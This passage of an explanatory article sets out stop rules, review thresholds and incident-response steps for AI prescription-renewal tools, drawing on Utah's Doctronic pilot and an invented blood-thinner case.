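The state can stop the Doctronic pilot because either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. A stop rule, by contrast, obliges someone to act when a condition is met. The signed agreement listed what Doctronic had to measure, such as how often physicians agreed with the AI, but set no passing thresholds, so it gave no basis for deciding whether a rate of 91% was acceptable. If Doctronic failed to meet its obligations, the office could ask for more reports and a plan.

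The state's newer agreements are stricter. For Nolla, the office requires at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no missed "hard stops" (conditions that must always block a prescription), before review can take place after the fact. Doctronic's 91% would have fallen below that threshold. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and the tool then automatically returns to full review. Still, reviewers can reach 95% agreement by approving everything, so a care provider that copies this rule should add a test with planted errors.

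The sample rules below are for a hypothetical clinic. Its AI issues 2,000 renewals a month, and physicians read a random 200 of them within five working days.

1. If a renewal may have contributed to a death, a hospital admission or a lasting injury, the physician on call stops the AI from renewing that drug the same day. One case is enough, and nobody has to prove first that the AI was at fault.
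2. If physicians find two or more harmful errors in a month's sample of 200, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes out, until the safety committee decides otherwise.
3. If physicians finish fewer than 180 of the 200 reviews on time, or the developer changes the model without notice, the AI stops issuing renewals and patients use the ordinary route.

The threshold in the second rule is a compromise. The figures below again assume that the physicians catch 60% of harmful errors. If the AI makes a harmful error in one of every 500 renewals, the rule will trigger in about 2.5% of months, or about once in three years. If it makes one in every 50, the rule will trigger in the first month 69% of the time and within two months 91% of the time. A threshold of one error would trigger for the worse tool in the first month 91% of the time, but would also interrupt the better one about every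 five months.

Even when the second rule works, it takes effect late. If one renewal in 50 had a harmful error, about 80 patients would receive a harmful renewal in two months. A clinic should find this unacceptable for blood thinners, and so needs to keep full review for those drugs. The timing of the sample also matters. Poursoltan and colleagues ask whether people find errors while they can still correct them. Under the monthly review in Utah's third phase, a patient could finish a 30-day supply before anyone looked at the renewal.

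The third rule covers the review, because a clinic that falls behind on its samples will find fewer errors and look safer. Under this rule, patients go to the ordinary route, because physicians who can't finish 200 reviews can't finish 2,000. That route must still exist during a pause. In Utah, a pharmacist can, without the prescriber's approval, dispense an emergency refill of a drug that isn't a controlled substance, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. A clinic without a similar backstop should keep some staff who can renew prescriptions by hand, or its patients will run out of medicine.

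### How pressure weakens a rule

Suppose the invented clinic's physicians find two harmful errors in March. By then the clinic has given its renewal staff other work, and the manager has already reported the savings. Reviewing all 2,000 renewals at two minutes each would take 67 hours a month that nobody has planned for. The tool stays on because people raise several objections to a pause, each of which may be reasonable. Someone suggests that one of the errors was minor. Someone else points out that the developer will release a better version next week, so the pause can wait, or that it would be fairer to judge the error rate over a whole quarter.

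Utah's pilot faces similar pressures. The office that supervises it must by law both protect the public and foster innovation. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Kirk Cullimore, the senator whose bill created the office, complained of "doom and gloom" around AI when the state announced the new pilots. At the same event, Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health said he expected up to 40% of today's care providers to have retired by 2035. Such a shortage would make a pause harder to defend, because patients may have nowhere else to go.

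Doctronic also has commercial reasons to avoid a pause. In January its founders were talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, and one founder told *Politico* that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor". A public suspension in Utah would have made it difficult to persuade other states of that.

None of this shows that anyone in Utah gave in. The state denied having any financial interest in the outcome, and its known changes to the Doctronic pilot have mostly made it stricter. But the original agreement had no numeric thresholds, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether officials had relaxed one.

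A care provider can make its rules harder to weaken by deciding the details before launch. It should define a harmful error with examples and name the person who applies each rule. It can let the committee tighten a threshold immediately but loosen one only when no breach is unresolved and the reasons are recorded. The provider should negotiate to remove contract terms that charge the full fee during a pause or set a minimum number of renewals, because they give it a reason to keep going. It should also publish every pause, so that staff and patients see pauses as routine. A long period without one may then prompt someone to ask whether the rules still work.

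### After suspected harm

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman takes rivaroxaban, a blood thinner. A hospital stops it after a stomach bleed, but her old prescription still looks active in the dispensing records. She doesn't remember which drug the hospital stopped, so she asks for a renewal and tells the AI she has had no problems with it. The AI renews the drug for 30 days. Ten days later her daughter rings the clinic to say her mother's stools are black, which can be a sign of bleeding.

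1. **Protect the patient.** A clinician speaks to the daughter at once and sends the woman to emergency care with a list of her drugs. The clinic also calls her usual doctor, who may not know about the renewal. In Doctronic's pilot, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports, the original prescriber gets no alert, and the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.
2. **Pause the tool.** Under the first stop rule, the physician on call stops the AI from renewing rivaroxaban the same day. It makes sense to include the other blood thinners, since the AI could make the same mistake with them. Renewals of acne cream can continue unless the fault turns out to be more general.
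3. **Preserve the records.** The clinic saves the conversation, the dispensing data the AI received, the model version, the drug list and any review. It does this before the developer repairs anything, because an update may make it impossible to reproduce the error.
4. **Look for others affected.** The longest renewal lasts 90 days, so the clinic searches the past 90 days for everyone whose blood thinner the AI renewed. Suppose that there are 600, and 45 of them have been in hospital recently. The clinic calls those 45 first. At ten minutes each, the calls take seven and a half hours.
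5. **Tell the patients.** The clinic tells the woman and her family that an AI renewed the drug, what it didn't know, and what the clinic is doing about it. It shouldn't wait until it is sure of the cause. The 45 patients need to hear why someone is asking about their tablets, and whom to call if they notice bleeding. Nobody should tell them simply to stop, because stopping a blood thinner suddenly can cause a stroke.
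6. **Report it.** The developer needs the details quickly, since other clinics may have the same fault. The clinic also reports to whichever regulator covers the tool. US hospitals must report a death that a medical device may have caused to FDA within ten working days, but that rule doesn't cover software that isn't a device. Under the signed agreement, Doctronic must report any adverse outcome from a renewal that it becomes aware of, though the clause sets no deadline. The clinic should therefore look up its own reporting duties before launch.
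7. **Decide on restart.** The safety committee decides, after hearing from someone who wasn't involved in the case. It can restart the tool with full review, restart it for fewer drugs, or withdraw it.

The committee will want to know why nobody caught the error. A physician who had reviewed the renewal beforehand, with only the AI's notes, would probably have approved it too. More review of the same kind wouldn't fix this, but access to hospital discharge records might. Utah considered requiring patients to give access to their health records or accept a free telehealth visit as a condition of renewal. In its memo, the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other, because a strict requirement would shut out some patients with the least access to care. It cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Encouragement seems a fair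 compromise for most drugs on the list. For blood thinners, the office proposed questions about bleeding before every refill and a physician visit at about 90 days. In the invented case, the questions might have prompted the woman to mention her stomach bleed, but the visit would have come too late.

The committee also has to test the repair. If the fault affects one blood-thinner renewal in 600, the clinic would see 250 renewals in a row without the fault about two-thirds of the time, even if the developer had fixed nothing. Instead of relying on such a run, the clinic should rerun the woman's case, the other 45, and some invented cases in which a hospital has stopped a drug that still looks active. The AI should not handle blood thinners until it refers every one of these cases to a physician.
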